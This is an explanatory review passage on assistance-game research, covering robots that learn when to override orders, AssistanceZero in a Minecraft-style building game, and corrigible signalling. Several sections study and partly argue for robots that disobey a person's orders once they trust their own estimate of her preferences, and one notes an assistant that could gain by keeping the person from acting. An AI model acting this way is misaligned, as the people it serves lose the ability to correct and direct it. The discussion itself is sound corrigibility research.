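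Suppose Alice prefers tea to coffee by 1 point but presses the wrong button one morning in five. Compared with always serving coffee, a robot that always obeys her earns 0.8 points more a day on average. A robot that has learned her preference always serves tea and earns 1 point more, so its autonomy advantage is 0.2, but it ignores a fifth of her orders.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. A robot that plans using the mean of a correct posterior does at least as well as an obedient one on every order. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually does better, and in the long run it follows only optimal orders. Less reliable people eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

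These results assume that the robot's model is right. The researchers also tested robots with the wrong features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed too much but still reached the maximum advantage. A robot that lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it. In the thesis that collects this work, Hadfield-Menell describes the misalignment from missing features as persistent, because the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions no matter how many orders it receives.

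The robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates the weights. It can choose the weights that make the person's orders most likely, ignoring the starting probabilities. A robot that does this will follow her first order if any weights could make that order the best one, and no other robot that acts on estimated weights is more obedient at that point. Its actions also don't depend on the value it assumes for β, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights. The robot that would be optimal with a perfect model has neither property, so Milli and colleagues suggest that the cruder method may be safer.

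They use the first property to detect missing features. Suppose a robot measures routes only by their length, and Alice orders the middle one of three because the shortest is muddy. Whatever weight the robot gives to length, the middle route can't be the best, because the shortest wins if steps are bad and the longest wins if they are good. Her order is therefore a sign that something else matters to her.

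The proposed check works as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which was ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each of those orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had seen.
3. If the answer is nearly always yes, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it goes on obeying for good.

A robot that checks for orders no weights can explain is less likely to mistake a missing feature for carelessness than one that relies on a low estimate of β. In simulations, a robot that used this check earned more than one that didn't when features were missing, and did just as well when it had the right features. The simulations had ten actions and a person whose errors followed the assumed model, so the check still needs a test with real people.

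Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. When the person orders the good action, the robot records an order it understands and would have followed, so it passes the check but still performs the bad action.

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better, and eventually decide for themselves when to obey. This only partly answers the objection about fully updated deference. It gives designers a reason to build in more obedience than the robot's own calculation supports, but gives the robot no reason to be that obedient.

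### Building houses with an assistant that cannot see the plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and both players can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns them 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1 point.

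An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks made it slightly more active. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from acting.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, uses these predictions to simulate the results of different moves. It scores each move by its average reward over the plans that still seem possible. With one simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's building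 actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated person used in training had a large effect on how useful the assistant was. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour with recordings of five people. The two models that only tried to maximise reward, one of them an approximation of the usual noisily rational person, predicted people's actions badly. They finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst. A network that imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, finishing 17%. With planning added, it finished 44%, and the researchers used that version for their main comparison.

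Collaborative Reward Design then asked 16 people to build a house, both alone and with help from each of two AI assistants and an expert human. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they had. The rival AI had learned to imitate an expert assistant, much as language models learn from sample answers before RLHF. The table combines the simulated results with the participants' ratings.

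| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and they broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

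This is good evidence that a system can act usefully while unsure about an enormous number of goals, but weaker evidence about reward design. Participants could see the plan as a transparent blueprint, so they always knew what they wanted, and the system received a correct score for every block during training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the assistant would let a person switch it off. They also did not compare it with full RLHF, because RLHF needs people to judge single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is better than one step up.

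They suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge the result against the task description. An assistant that only fooled the simulated user would get a low score. Sun and colleagues already used much the same method to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. Neither method accounts for anything the hidden description leaves out.

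### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a solution close to the best. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with such a guarantee. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what the assistant does.

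The players start without a common language, so they have to work out what her actions mean while using those actions to earn reward. Even with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn the search for a good pair into a well-studied kind of optimisation problem with diminishing returns, for which good approximate methods exist.

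Their methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^¼ over T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With a code, agreed in advance, that links her sequences of actions to strategies for the assistant, the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and the same cut takes 100 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

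The guarantee requires both players to follow the prescribed methods. The person has to run her own learning algorithm, which must change strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas in reward design the system can't observe the intended reward. The theorem therefore shows that the two players can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't cover the difficulty that inverse reward design addresses.

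### Corrections that the robot cannot understand

A robot may be willing to learn and still leave the person no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with toy blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the person going first. They can build a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

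The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one could start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If the robot gives the wide shape a probability of b and sees her place a block at the side, the probability rises to

2b / (1 + b).

Suppose b is 0.2. After she places her block at the side, the probability that she wants the wide shape is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, she can't get the wide one built. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula is already for someone who never errs.

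The robot can solve this by assuming that she chooses her move with its interpretation in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, which can only mean that shape. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. She can now get either shape with a single move, whatever the robot believed at the start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the whole game if every goal has its own signalling action and the person gives up nothing by using it. The office supplies game would not meet this condition, because the person had to give up 0.02 points to send her signal. Checking the condition and finding the strategy takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The proof assumes perfectly rational players, and the only test was the block example, with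 simulated people.

This conclusion is in tension with Milli and Dragan's finding that it is safer to assume people are not teaching. The block example shows the risk of each assumption. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% the tall one. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The robot that expects a signal is always right if people do signal. If they don't, people who want the tall shape still place their block at the side half the time. The robot then builds them the wide shape, so it is right only 60% of the time overall.

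Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so leaves them more control. Someone who gets the wrong shape can learn to signal for the right one next time. With the literal robot, a person who wants the wide shape has no such signal to learn. This is a good argument for the pragmatic robot when people will use it repeatedly, but a weaker one when they get a single try.

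"Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in Carey's paper. The person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, but if she wants a shape that isn't on the list, the robot will interpret her move as clear evidence that she wants one of the listed shapes.
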